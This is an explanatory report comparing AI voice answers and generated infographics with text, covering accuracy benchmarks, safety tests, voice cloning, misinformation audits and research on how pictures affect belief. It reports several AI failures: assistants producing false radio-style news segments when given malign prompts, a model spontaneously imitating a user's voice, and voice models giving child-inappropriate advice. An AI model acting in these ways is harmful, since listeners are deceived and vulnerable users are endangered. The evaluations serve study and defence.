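Speaking also gives a system less chance to correct its mistakes. A model that writes can reason and revise before it shows anything, but a live voice system has to start speaking almost at once. If it says to run the tap for two minutes and then corrects the time, the listener may already have turned the tap off.

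### Are spoken answers less accurate?

In September 2025, voice systems answered questions much less accurately than text models. Lin and colleagues took 2,931 questions from established written tests, reworded them for speech, and tested 12 voice systems and several leading text models on them. On factual questions, GPT-5 answered 48.3 percent correctly in text, while GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model at the time, answered 27.4 percent correctly. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 scored 74.8 percent and GPT-realtime 6.1 percent. Across all five types of task, the best text models averaged 54.0 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for voice.

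GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of speech, and Lin and colleagues don't claim that they do. They found that extra thinking time barely helped the voice systems. They also built a system in which GPT-5 worked out the answer and a faster model, Llama 3.3, narrated it. This system was more accurate than ordinary voice systems but much less accurate than GPT-5 in text, and the narration introduced new errors. GPT-Live similarly delegates to a stronger model, so it may make the same kind of mistake.

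Voice agents also did worse than text agents on practical tasks. In *τ-Voice*, a benchmark from March 2026, the best voice provider completed 51 percent of tasks with studio-quality audio and American accents, while GPT-5 completed 85 percent by text. Voice did better in a second set of figures, pooled over two runs, where providers scored between 42 and 68 percent with clean audio and GPT-5 scored 82 percent. With more realistic sound, the voice scores fell to between 29 and 43 percent. For most providers, though, the switch from text to clean speech lowered scores more than the noise and accents did.

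GPT-Live is newer than the systems in both studies. OpenAI reports that it substantially outperforms Advanced Voice Mode on expert-level science questions and on finding obscure information online. Those comparisons are between two voice systems, but a user choosing between speaking and typing would need to know how GPT-Live compares with GPT-5.5 in writing.

### Are they less safe?

OpenAI made a more controlled comparison with GPT-4o in 2024. It converted written safety tests into speech, gave them to the same model, and graded transcripts of the replies. The model avoided unsafe content in 95 percent of the text tests and 93 percent of the audio tests. The difference is small, but the test used synthetic speech, and real speech could give a different result. OpenAI also noted anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions, which are all common in kitchens, weakened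 the safeguards.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on matched text and speech in English and Chinese. When the words themselves were harmful, models refused speech about as often as text. But they were often less fair when given speech, and worse at protecting secrets such as account numbers.

The models did worse when the words were harmless and only the sound signalled a risk. In one test, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. A suitable reply would tell the child to ask an adult, but models often gave the usual instructions. Many of the leading models could identify the speaker as a child when asked directly, and they responded properly when the text said so, but they didn't use the information when only the voice revealed it. Wang and colleagues call this the "speech grounding gap", and they found it even after reminding the models that the speaker's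 voice and the background might matter. A chatbot that can hear a child's voice may therefore still give the child burn advice meant for adults, including any medicine doses.

For ordinary harmful requests, however, *RedVox*, a multilingual study from June 2026, found higher odds of unsafe or controversial replies to speech and other audio input than to text. The effect varied by model and was large for two open models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral. Every non-English language showed a significantly larger effect than English in at least one audio condition.

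The choice of model mattered most. Voxtral's odds of a harmful response were 30 times those of GPT-Realtime-2. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if one model failed on 1 percent of requests, a model with 30 times the odds would fail on about 23 percent. This difference may explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, since an average depends heavily on which models a study includes.

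OpenAI published comparisons of GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode but not with text. On difficult recordings from users who had agreed to share them, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safe handling of illicit behaviour, up from 0.74, and 0.96 for self-harm, up from 0.89. Its score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI built this test around cases that older models handled badly, so a new model would probably score better on it even without a general improvement.

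Safety checks are also harder to time in speech. A developer can hold back a picture until a filter has examined it, but checking a whole spoken reply before playing it would make the exchange too slow for conversation. GPT-Live's safeguards run during the conversation. According to OpenAI, they can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text, or end the call. The listener may still hear some unsafe words before a check takes effect.

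### Imitating a voice

While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model began speaking in a voice like the user's without being asked. The model continues a token sequence that includes the user's speech, and one plausible continuation is more speech from the same person.

OpenAI trained the model on preset voices made with actors and added a separate classifier that cuts off the output if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice, and about 4 percent of its alarms in English were false (a precision of 0.96). GPT-Live also uses a fixed set of voices, nine of them in ChatGPT, and has safeguards against impersonating real people.

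Open models offer no such assurance. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) presents "zero-shot voice cloning" as a feature. The Talker gets its own prompt specifying the target voice, which it can imitate without further training. Chen trained Qwen3-Omni's Talker to use the voices of two speakers from research collections, with about 23 minutes of recordings per speaker. At first, around half the generated sentences ended in a burst of noise, because common software encoded the end of each recording differently from the original codec. Padding the recordings fixed this, and Chen published the tools.

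Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out any classifier. The recording could then also have the voice of the burns surgeon whose face appeared on the butter poster. OpenAI added a hidden watermark to GPT-Live's audio in July 2026. A later section covers what such watermarks can establish.

### False claims in a newsreader's voice

*Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) tested whether the voice assistants ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ would repeat falsehoods on request. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published the audit on February 19. It used 20 false claims, five each on health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation.

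The auditors tested each claim with three prompts, or 60 prompts per assistant. An innocent prompt asked whether the claim was true. A leading prompt assumed it was true and asked how or why it had happened. A malign prompt asked for a script, such as a radio news segment, that presented the claim as fact.

Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 of its 60 answers (23 percent), ChatGPT Voice in 13 (22 percent) and Alexa+ in none. On the 20 malign prompts, which asked for a falsehood, the rates for ChatGPT and Gemini were 45 and 50 percent. The article is inconsistent about which rate belongs to which, but they differ by only one answer. ChatGPT and Gemini therefore each failed on only three to five of the 40 innocent and leading prompts, a much lower rate than on the malign ones.

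ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live handled false health claims better than political ones. ChatGPT repeated none of the health claims, and when asked for a radio segment calling the hepatitis B vaccine unsafe, it debunked the idea. Gemini repeated one. On foreign disinformation, Gemini failed in 6 of 15 answers and ChatGPT in 5. Both produced a radio-style segment claiming that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims.

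Amazon credited Alexa+'s result to partnerships with news organisations and to its safeguards. Blachez and colleagues suggest that access to accurate news can prevent false claims, but the audit can't distinguish that effect from the effect of a stricter refusal policy. The audit also didn't test the same prompts in writing, so it doesn't show that speech made the assistants more likely to mislead. The results predate GPT-Live, and with five claims per topic, one answer can change a rate considerably.

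### Does a voice make people rely on it more?

OpenAI warned in 2024 that a humanlike voice might lead people to trust false statements too much. It also tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, using more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Participants heard audio clips or held conversations, with either GPT-4o or a human speaking, and then reported their party preferences in hypothetical contests. The AI clips shifted opinion 78 percent as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65 percent as much as the human conversations. A week later, the AI's effects had almost vanished.

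Political preferences are a poor guide to how people respond to first aid advice, because people often have firm views on parties, while someone asking how long to cool a burn usually has no settled opinion.

In a 2025 study of emotional reliance, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. At first, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and emotional dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. The trial did not test whether participants noticed wrong answers. To learn whether voice makes bad advice more convincing, researchers would need to give people the same mistaken instructions in speech and in writing, then count how many follow them.

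## How often are generated infographics correct?

A user can give a chatbot the facts for an infographic or rely on it to supply them. If someone pastes in a table of burn injuries by age group, the infographic is correct if it shows those numbers. With a prompt like "burn guide, one page", the model must also get the facts right. Most published tests put the facts in the prompt, so they measure how faithfully a model draws what it is given, which is easier.

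The most detailed test of this kind is *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a standard set of tasks for comparing models. It appeared in January 2026 and at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best of the ten models tested, getting 49 percent of infographics completely right.

### How IGenBench works

Tang and colleagues collected 42,315 real infographics from the data publishers Statista and Visual Capitalist and from an earlier research collection. They sorted them by type, removed near-duplicates and illegible examples, and kept 600 that cover 30 types, from pie charts to flow diagrams.

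For each infographic, an AI model wrote a prompt that described the layout, gave the exact wording, and ended with a table of the underlying data. People then corrected the model's mistakes. One prompt describes a page on the world's most visited websites, with 15 circles sized by number of visits, an icon beside each, and a legend listing four countries. Nano Banana Pro drew 16 circles and got some of the colours wrong.

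The researchers also prepared 5,259 yes/no questions, or about 8.8 per infographic. Many come straight from the prompt, such as whether a particular title appears at the top left. Others check three things that visualisation experts consider essential: that every data item appears with no extras, that the items follow any requested order, and that sizes reflect the values. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer the questions about each generated picture. A partly correct or ambiguous element counted as a failure.

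The benchmark has two main scores. Let s(q) be 1 if the picture passes question q, and 0 if it fails. Question-level accuracy is the share of all questions passed:

Q-ACC = sum of s(q) over all questions ÷ number of questions

Infographic-level accuracy is the share of pictures with no failures at all:

I-ACC = number of infographics with s(q) = 1 for every question ÷ number of infographics

A picture that passes eight of its nine questions adds eight passes to the first score and nothing to the second.

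### What the ten models scored

The models date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI put GPT-Image-1.5 into ChatGPT in December 2025. In the table, "data completeness" covers questions about whether all the data items appear, and "data encoding" covers whether sizes, colours and positions reflect the values.

| Model | Questions passed | Data completeness | Data encoding | Infographics wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
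| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 84% | 86% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61% | 34% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 55% | 38% | 48% | 12% |
| Nano Banana | 48% | 18% | 31% | 2% |
| Qwen-Image | 36% | 10% | 13% | 1% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 35% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| P-Image | 34% | 8% | 15% | 0% |
| Image-01 | 13% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1 | 11% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 10% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Average | 39% | 21% | 26% | 7% |

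Data completeness had the lowest average of the ten question types, 0.21, and decorative elements had the highest, 0.66. A typical model was about three times as likely to pass a question about a cartoon or an icon as one about whether all the data were there. This fits how image generators are trained, with no separate penalty for a missing or misdrawn value.

The models tended to be less accurate when they had more data to show. Across the 600 prompts, the correlation between the length of the data table and average accuracy was −0.56, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as tables grew. Nano Banana Pro did best on long prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 did worst. The models were also more accurate on familiar charts, averaging 0.53 on pie charts but only 0.25 on bump charts, which trace how rankings change over time.

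Data can also go missing in ordinary use. Staff at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, gave Nano Banana Pro their IT department's 2025 statistics and asked for a festive infographic. According to Berkeley Lab's *IT Holiday Infographic*, one section of the statistics disappeared and the section on security became an ice castle with a happy elf. The staff could see what was missing because they had the original statistics, but a colleague who received only the picture probably couldn't.

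### From single questions to whole pages

Passing 90 percent of questions sounds much better than getting 49 percent of pages right, but small error rates add up quickly. If Nano Banana Pro had an independent 0.90 chance of passing each question, the share of flawless infographics would be:

0.90^8.8 ≈ 0.40

The observed share is nine points higher. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the sampling error with 600 infographics is only about four points either way. The errors probably cluster, so some infographics have several and more of the others have none. For example, suppose the model passes 97 percent of questions on an easy half of the infographics and 83 percent on a hard half. It still passes 90 percent overall, but about 76 percent of the easy infographics and 19 percent of the hard ones would be flawless, which averages 48 percent.

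Tang and colleagues found that different types of error were only weakly correlated. Within a model, the correlation between any two question types was at most 0.21, and most were below 0.10. Correlations this weak are still enough for errors to cluster. In the example of easy and hard halves, the correlation between two questions on the same page is only about 0.05.

Clustering also explains why Seedream 4.5 passed more questions in the table than GPT-Image-1.5 but produced half as many flawless infographics. GPT-Image-1.5 seems to have drawn a minority of the infographics very well and many others badly, while Seedream's mistakes were spread more evenly.

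Nano Banana Pro's flawed infographics were mostly correct. It failed about 0.9 questions per infographic on average, and 51 percent of its infographics had at least one failure, so a flawed infographic failed about 1.7 of its 8.8 questions on average. This helps someone who will correct the infographic before using it, but a reader who looks for obvious garbling as a warning will often find none.

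If errors were independent, a model would need to pass about 99.4 percent of questions to get 95 percent of infographics entirely right, since 0.994^8.8 is roughly 0.95. Its error rate would have to fall from one question in ten to about one in 170. If errors still clustered in the same infographics, the model could reach 95 percent with a slightly higher error rate.

### What "wholly right" leaves out

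The 49 percent figure is harsh in one respect, because a page fails for a missing robot cartoon as well as for a missing row of data, even though only the missing row could mislead anyone.

It is more lenient in other respects. When writing questions about size, the AI model was instructed to treat severe distortions and clear contradictions as failures, so a bar for 47 percent drawn at the height of 52 would probably pass. The model was also told not to write a separate question for each row of data, so a single wrong number in a crowded chart could be missed. The share of pages with every number and every length correct may therefore be lower than 49 percent.

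To check whether the models might have seen the original infographics in training, Tang and colleagues built another test from 100 infographics that Visual Capitalist published after December 2025. Most models scored about the same as before, but GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 52 to 29 percent of questions passed. The researchers suspect that it had seen some of the older examples. The drop could also have occurred because the new infographics contained more data, which this model handles especially badly. Either way, its score in the table may overstate how well it draws a user's own data.

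### Ninety-nine misleading infographics out of a hundred

*When AI Lies with Charts*, a conference paper from June 2026, reports a much worse result for Nano Banana Pro, with at least one misleading element in 99 of 100 infographics. The infographics covered 20 themes. A human expert and an AI model annotated them using a published classification of the ways charts mislead. The recurring faults were invented data, inconsistent use of size or colour, unsuitable chart types, incomplete charts, and misleading framing.

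The figure is compatible with IGenBench's 49 percent, because the two studies count different things. A page with a badly chosen chart can pass every IGenBench question if the chart is drawn faithfully, whereas the taxonomy also covers the choice of chart, the framing, and the origin of the data. When the list of possible faults is long, few pages have none. In an invented example with 20 independent faults, each affecting one page in five, 99 percent of pages would have at least one. This kind of count also gives an awkward choice of chart the same weight as a made-up death rate.

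Accuracy depends heavily on where the numbers came from. A model that receives a topic but no data has to recall figures, search for them or make them up. Invented data were a prominent fault, which suggests that at least some prompts left the model to supply the numbers. If so, the 99 percent figure applies more to requests like "make me an infographic about household debt" than to requests that include a table of data. Requests without data are realistic and probably riskier.

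The sample is large enough to show that the rate was very high under these conditions. However, the result depends on one image model and on the judgment of one human and an AI annotator of uncertain skill. A second expert might have excused many of the milder faults.

Visual design errors were about as common in the AI infographics as in an earlier collection of web charts. Bad or untraceable data and contradictions between parts of a graphic also stood out. A person making a chart normally starts from a dataset, even if the design is poor, whereas an image generator can produce something that looks like a chart without using a dataset.

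### Scientific illustrations

Much visual advice contains no charts. A burn guide, for example, is mostly labelled objects and arrows, so benchmarks of scientific diagrams may be a closer match, although none of them tests first-aid pages. A later section covers errors in medical drawings.

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (June 2026) is a benchmark that uses 1,300 illustrations from Nature Portfolio journals. The illustrations cover physics and materials, geography and ecology, and biology and medicine, but don't include data plots. The researchers broke each one into objects, pieces of text, relations such as arrows, and layout features. Experts with doctorates wrote prompts, and nine models generated images from them in April 2026.

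The benchmark has three scores, each from 0 to 1. Instruction faithfulness measures how much of the content required by the prompt appears correctly, with half marks for some partial errors. Reasoning enrichment measures how many useful details from the published illustration the model adds without being asked. Semantic precision is the share of the generated content that is supported by either the prompt or the published illustration.

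GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, scored highest on instruction faithfulness (0.66) and reasoning enrichment (0.33). Nano Banana Pro scored 0.63 and 0.28 on these measures, but did slightly better than GPT Image 2 on semantic precision (0.73 against 0.70).

The first score varies widely between kinds of content. For GPT Image 2, it averages 0.89 for layout, 0.81 for objects, 0.57 for relations and 0.39 for text. Relations matter a great deal in instructions, because an arrow that points the wrong way can reverse two steps. Text is marked strictly, which may partly explain the low score for a model known for its lettering. A label with different wording gets no credit even if it is correct, and a label with the right words attached to the wrong object gets half.

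The low enrichment scores don't necessarily indicate mistakes either, since two good illustrators might add different details. Precision has a similar limit. About half of the text GPT Image 2 produced had no support in the prompt or the original, but some of it could still have been true.

Results were much better on a second benchmark. In *SciIR*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested models on 800 scientific illustrations and scored them on scientific laws, the structure of objects, processes, and text. An illustration passes in an area only if it passes every question there. Nano Banana Pro's final score was 95 percent, compared with 62 percent for GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's model from spring 2025, and 55 percent for Seedream 4.5.

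The 95 percent is close to the average of Nano Banana Pro's scores in the four areas (96, 95, 97 and 90), not the share of illustrations that were right in all four. That share could be as low as 78 percent if each failure fell on a different illustration.

That would still be much higher than 49 percent. The subject matter may be easier, because a schematic drawing has no bars to measure. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, may also have been lenient. It wrote the questions and marked the answers, and Nano Banana Pro is built on it. If both models make the same error about how a cell divides, the judge could approve a drawing that contains the error. Ma and colleagues did not test for this.

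The third benchmark, *AIBench*, tests diagrams that explain how an AI method works. Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models the methods sections of 300 research papers and asked for a diagram of each. Another model then used only the diagrams to try to answer 5,704 multiple-choice questions about each method's components, the connections between them, the stages of the process, and the overall purpose. The accuracy score is the share it answered correctly.

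Averaged over those four levels, Nano Banana Pro scored 83 percent, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 63 percent, and the human-made diagrams published in the papers scored 75 percent. Liao and colleagues suggest that people leave out parts they expect readers to take for granted. Generated diagrams can therefore be more complete than human ones, but that doesn't mean they mislead less, because people may have left parts out on purpose to simplify the published diagrams.

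The same study allows a rough comparison with code. Diagrams that Gemini 2.5 Flash drew by writing SVG code averaged 85 percent on the four levels, slightly above Nano Banana Pro, but scored 43 out of 100 for appearance, against Nano Banana Pro's 55. *PaperBanana* (2026) shows the same trade-off in data plots. Its image-model plots looked better than code-drawn ones but contained more invented numbers and repeated elements. That comparison uses selected examples, so it gives no error rate.

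### Can a model mark another model's pictures?

Almost all of these scores depend on an AI judge, because having people inspect thousands of pictures is slow and expensive. A judge that is good enough to rank image models can still be unreliable about an individual page.

For IGenBench, three computer science students answered the same questions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the model's across repeated samples. Tang and colleagues tried eleven other models as judges, and none reached 0.80. GPT-5-mini reached 0.70, and several open models scored much lower.

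Gemini was least reliable on questions about data encoding, where errors are hardest for readers to spot. It disagreed with the students on 12.1 percent of these questions, mostly because it missed distortions that the students saw, compared with 2.5 percent of questions about titles.

Because a Google model was judging Google's image generators, the researchers also tried judges from OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu on 30 of the infographics. The rankings barely changed. Gemini was the strictest judge of Nano Banana Pro, passing it on 89 percent of questions, while the other two passed it on 91 and 92 percent. These differences grow when whole pages are scored. If each page had 8.8 independent questions, a pass rate of 89 percent would leave 36 percent of pages flawless, and a rate of 92 percent would leave 48 percent. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the exact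 figure of 49 percent.

The judges in the scientific benchmarks also vary in how closely they agree with experts. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*, three experts rated each of 1,080 pictures, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with GPT-5.4's. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the correlation between the judge and human experts was 0.69 on 200 cases. That accounts for a little under half of the variation in the experts' scores, which is another reason for caution about the 95 percent.

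Asking specific questions about a diagram seems to produce better judgments than asking for an overall score. Liao and colleagues compared the rankings produced by several methods with a ranking by human experts. Their question-based method had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the experts, compared with 0.71 for asking a model to choose between pairs of diagrams and 0.60 for asking it for a score. Each ranking had only six entries, so moving one or two of them would change these figures considerably.

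A February 2026 experiment had a similar result. In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda (2026) showed an AI agent deliberately flawed charts, some with manipulated axes, without telling it to look for errors. The agent often still rated them fairly high for beauty and readability. A user who asks a chatbot "is this infographic good?" may get a similarly favorable answer. Asking whether the axis starts at zero would probably work better.

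Misleading charts can also cause models to misread them. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) analysed more than 16,000 responses to 1,600 charts, some of them manipulated, and found that deceptive designs often misled even advanced models. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (2026), models answered questions about misleading charts no better, on average, than random guessing. The best methods, which had models work from a table of the chart's data or from a redrawn version, improved accuracy by up to 19.6 percentage points.

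Detecting misleading charts is also hard. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) tested leading models, rule-based programs and specially trained classifiers, and concluded that the task remains very challenging. This weakens confidence in the AI part of the annotation in *When AI Lies with Charts*, and limits how well a chatbot can check its own picture before sending it.

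### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and later

Nobody appears to have published IGenBench scores for ChatGPT Images 2.0, 2.5 or 2.6, or for Google's 2026 models. The best evidence on a newer model is the April test of GPT Image 2 and its predecessor, GPT Image 1.5, in *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*.

Instruction faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.66 between the two versions. About two-thirds of that gain came from layout, where the score rose from 0.71 to 0.89. The score for relations rose from 0.53 to 0.57, and the score for text from 0.36 to 0.39. Because the newer model's layout improved much more than its content, its remaining errors could be harder to notice.

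Other results for recent models are weaker evidence of correctness. IMG.LY's *GenAI Benchmarks*, a test by a company that sells design software, scored 26 models on whether required words appeared without misspellings or omissions. GPT Image 2, GPT Image 2.5 Flare and Nano Banana 2.1 all got full marks in 24 runs each. GPT Image 1.5 did too, yet it passed only 60 percent of IGenBench's questions about titles. Spelling a short phrase on a sign is evidently much easier than fitting all the wording into a crowded infographic.

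GPT Image 2 also led the Arena ranking, which is based on people's votes, by more than 240 points in April, according to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, that lead means winning about 80 percent of votes against the runner-up. Tang and colleagues compared an earlier version of the voting with their own results for seven models and found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings. People who vote for the better-looking picture therefore often choose the more accurate model, but not always. GPT-Image-1.5, for example, came first in the votes and third on IGenBench.

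The April test may also underrate what a paying ChatGPT user gets. The researchers used GPT Image 2 through its API with default settings and accepted the first picture unedited, whereas ChatGPT's thinking mode adds search and checking. A fair test would give the same infographic requests to the quick and thinking modes, with and without a data table, and have people check every number in the results.

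## Do people believe a picture more than the same words?

An error in an infographic matters more if people accept it more readily than the same error in writing. To test this directly, researchers could give some people a chatbot's written advice on burns and others the same advice as an infographic, with the same mistake in both, and count how many in each group believe the mistake. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes mostly from psychology studies using ordinary photographs, charts and brain scans, where adding a picture raised belief slightly under some conditions and not at all under others.

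### Photographs that carry no evidence

In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), psychologists in New Zealand and Canada, tested how people judge claims shown beside a photograph that has no bearing on whether the claims are true. They showed students the names of celebrities, half of them alive and half dead. Some students had to decide quickly whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true, and the others judged "This famous person is dead." Half the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work, such as one of John Key, New Zealand's prime minister at the time, at a podium.

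When students saw a photograph of a celebrity, they were more likely to agree that the person was alive, but also more likely to agree that the person was dead. The photographs therefore did more than make the celebrities look alive, which would have reduced agreement with "dead". The effect was clear for unfamiliar names, in experiments with 92 and 48 students, but not for familiar ones. Another 70 students judged trivia such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", sometimes beside a photograph of macadamia nuts. Photographs again made them more likely to answer "true", mainly on hard questions. The researchers called this effect truthiness, the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

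The drawing of a hand under a tap in a burn guide is similar to the macadamia photograph. It shows what cooling a burn looks like, but it isn't evidence of whether cooling should last two minutes or twenty.

In one of the experiments, half of the 54 students saw photographs beside some of the names, and the other half saw short descriptions of the same photographs, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did, which suggests that any related detail can have the effect, whether or not it is visual. But with only about 27 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

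### Ease of processing

The leading explanation is that a related picture makes a claim easier to process. It brings connected ideas to mind, which makes the claim easier to imagine, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Repeating a statement can have a similar effect. A rival explanation is that people treat a photograph as evidence, since most photographs record something real and a speaker who includes one presumably has a reason.

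Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, tested whether photographs raise belief by making a claim easier to process or by serving as evidence. They used claims that compare two things, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Roses". People reading this think about shrimp before they compare them with roses, so a photograph of shrimp should make the claim easier to process and a photograph of roses should make it harder. If people took photographs as evidence, either one should raise belief.

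In each of two experiments, about 600 people judged claims about either familiar goods or obscure ones such as betel. In the first experiment, a photograph of the item named first raised the share of "true" answers about obscure goods from 52.6 to 61.5 percent, but made almost no difference for familiar goods. A photograph of the item named second lowered the share for familiar goods from 53.6 to 45.8 percent. The second experiment showed the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects.

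Ease of processing predicts all of these results, including the drop. The photographs might also have made their subjects seem more important, and so more likely to have gone up in price, but that wouldn't explain why familiarity mattered. If ease of processing is the right explanation, pictures should increase belief most when the viewer can't already imagine the subject. Someone who has never seen a hydrogel dressing would be more easily persuaded by a picture of one than a nurse would, and also less likely to notice that a burn guide recommends the wrong dressing.

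### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight experiments on the limits of the effect. In three of them, each person saw some claims with related photographs, some with unrelated ones and some with none. Related photographs shifted people's bias towards "true" by 0.16 on a standard statistical measure, enough to move someone who would otherwise say "true" half the time to about 56 percent. Unrelated photographs, such as a lizard beside a claim about thermometers, made no difference on average.

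Unrelated photographs lowered belief by 0.10 on the same measure among people who saw no related ones. The effect of related photographs disappeared when each person saw either only claims with photographs or only claims without. Two such experiments, with 301 people each, gave a combined estimate of −0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.07). People apparently judge how easy a claim feels by comparing it with others they have just seen.

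Using a chatbot could resemble either situation. A person who gets some answers as plain text and others with pictures can compare them, so the illustrated answers might seem a little more credible. Someone who receives a single infographic from a friend has nothing to compare it with.

Pictures had no significant effect in three experiments that resembled social media more closely. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, asked students in Norway and Germany to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Every student saw statements with and without pictures, the design in which truthiness normally appears. The researchers also varied the source and, in two experiments, whether the student had seen the statement before. The table gives the change in average rating associated with each feature.

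| Experiment | Related picture | Credible source | Earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (87 students) | +0.02 | +0.30 | not tested |
| 2 (91 students) | +0.03 | +0.38 | +0.17 |
| 3 (64 students) | +0.05 | +0.41 | +0.25 |

In the third experiment, the credible sources were real news outlets that the researchers had assigned to the statements. Students still believed those statements more. People might likewise believe a generated burn guide more if it falsely named a real hospital as its source, and the false source would probably increase belief more than a better drawing would.

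Other results are mixed. Smelter and Calvillo (2020), in *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines*, found in four experiments with 659 people that pictures made headlines seem more accurate, with similar effects for true and false ones. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reported an earlier trivia experiment in which the effect lasted. But Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, found that photographs did not bias people towards "true", either immediately or 48 hours later. The effect is usually small when it occurs. Nadarevic and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 0.23 standard deviations.

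Newman and Schwarz (2024) argue in their review, *Misinformed by images*, that laboratory experiments may understate the effect of pictures outside the lab. Participants have to read every claim, whereas people scrolling through a feed may skip one that has no picture. This matters when someone shares a butter-on-burns poster online, but less when someone asks a chatbot about burns, because that person was going to read the answer anyway.

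### A bar chart for a cold medicine

Unlike a decorative photograph, a chart displays the claim itself. Tal and Wansink (2014) reported in *Blinded with science* that even a trivial chart persuades people. Their participants read that a new drug cut the share of people catching a cold from 87 to 47 percent, and some also saw those two numbers as bars. One of the 29 people with the chart doubted that the drug reduced illness, compared with 10 of the 31 who had only the text. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts persuade because people associate them with science.

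Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications with 623 people and could not reproduce the result. In the first replication, 87 percent of people shown the chart and 90 percent of those without it believed the drug worked. The text-only groups in the original study had been unusually sceptical. In that study's second experiment, the text-only group rated their belief in the drug at 4.7 on a nine-point scale, while the matching group in the replication averaged 6.5.

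Each original experiment had only about 60 people, so chance could have produced some of that scepticism. The original study's second experiment also used American students, whereas most of the replications used paid online workers from many countries. Still, the larger set of experiments is better evidence, and it gives little reason to think that a plain, accurate chart makes people believe a claim they would otherwise doubt.

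Dragicevic and Jansen also tested whether the chart helped people understand the drug's effect. Participants imagined 20 people who would catch a cold without the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one with it. The best answer was 11, since 47 ÷ 87 × 20 is about 10.8. People who saw the chart made errors 35 percent smaller on average.

The text in that experiment gave its numbers as words, which may have made them hard to take in. In the next two experiments, the text-only group also saw the key numbers as numerals. Errors were then 9 and 22 percent smaller with a chart than with text alone, and either difference could have been due to chance. Across the four replications, the chart seemed to improve understanding slightly but not to increase persuasion.

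### Brain scans and brain words

In 2008 the psychologists McCabe and Castel reported that people rated the reasoning in articles about the brain more highly when the articles included a brain image. Academics in law, medicine and education took up the finding, and some worried that brain scans would sway courts.

*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications of the experiment that had produced the largest effect, with 1,971 people in all. Participants read a news article about using brain scans to detect lies, with or without a brain image, and rated their agreement with its conclusion from 1 to 4. In the original experiment, the image raised agreement by 0.26 points. Combining the old and new results gave an estimate of 0.07 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14).

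Words had a larger effect than the brain image. Michael and colleagues also repeated another 2008 experiment, in which neuroscience language made bad explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying. When five replications with 797 people were combined with the original, the language raised satisfaction ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. That is 6.7 percent of the scale's range, compared with 2.4 percent for the brain image.

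The article about lie detection already contained neuroscience language before anyone added an image, so this isn't a clean comparison between words and pictures. Most people also can't interpret a brain scan, so adding one may not make the article easier to process. A drawing of a hand under a tap is much easier to interpret and could have a larger effect.

### Distorted charts

The bars in the replications were accurate. A distorted chart is more dangerous because its shapes don't match its numbers. If 83 percent of untreated people and 63 percent of treated people catch a cold, starting the axis at 60 makes the first bar nearly eight times as tall as the second, instead of about a third taller.

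Tal and Wansink gave some people a chart whose axis didn't start at zero and found no significant difference, but the experiment had only 56 participants, split among at least three groups. Dragicevic and Jansen left this version out of their replications because Pandey and colleagues had already established in 2015 that such distortions mislead readers.

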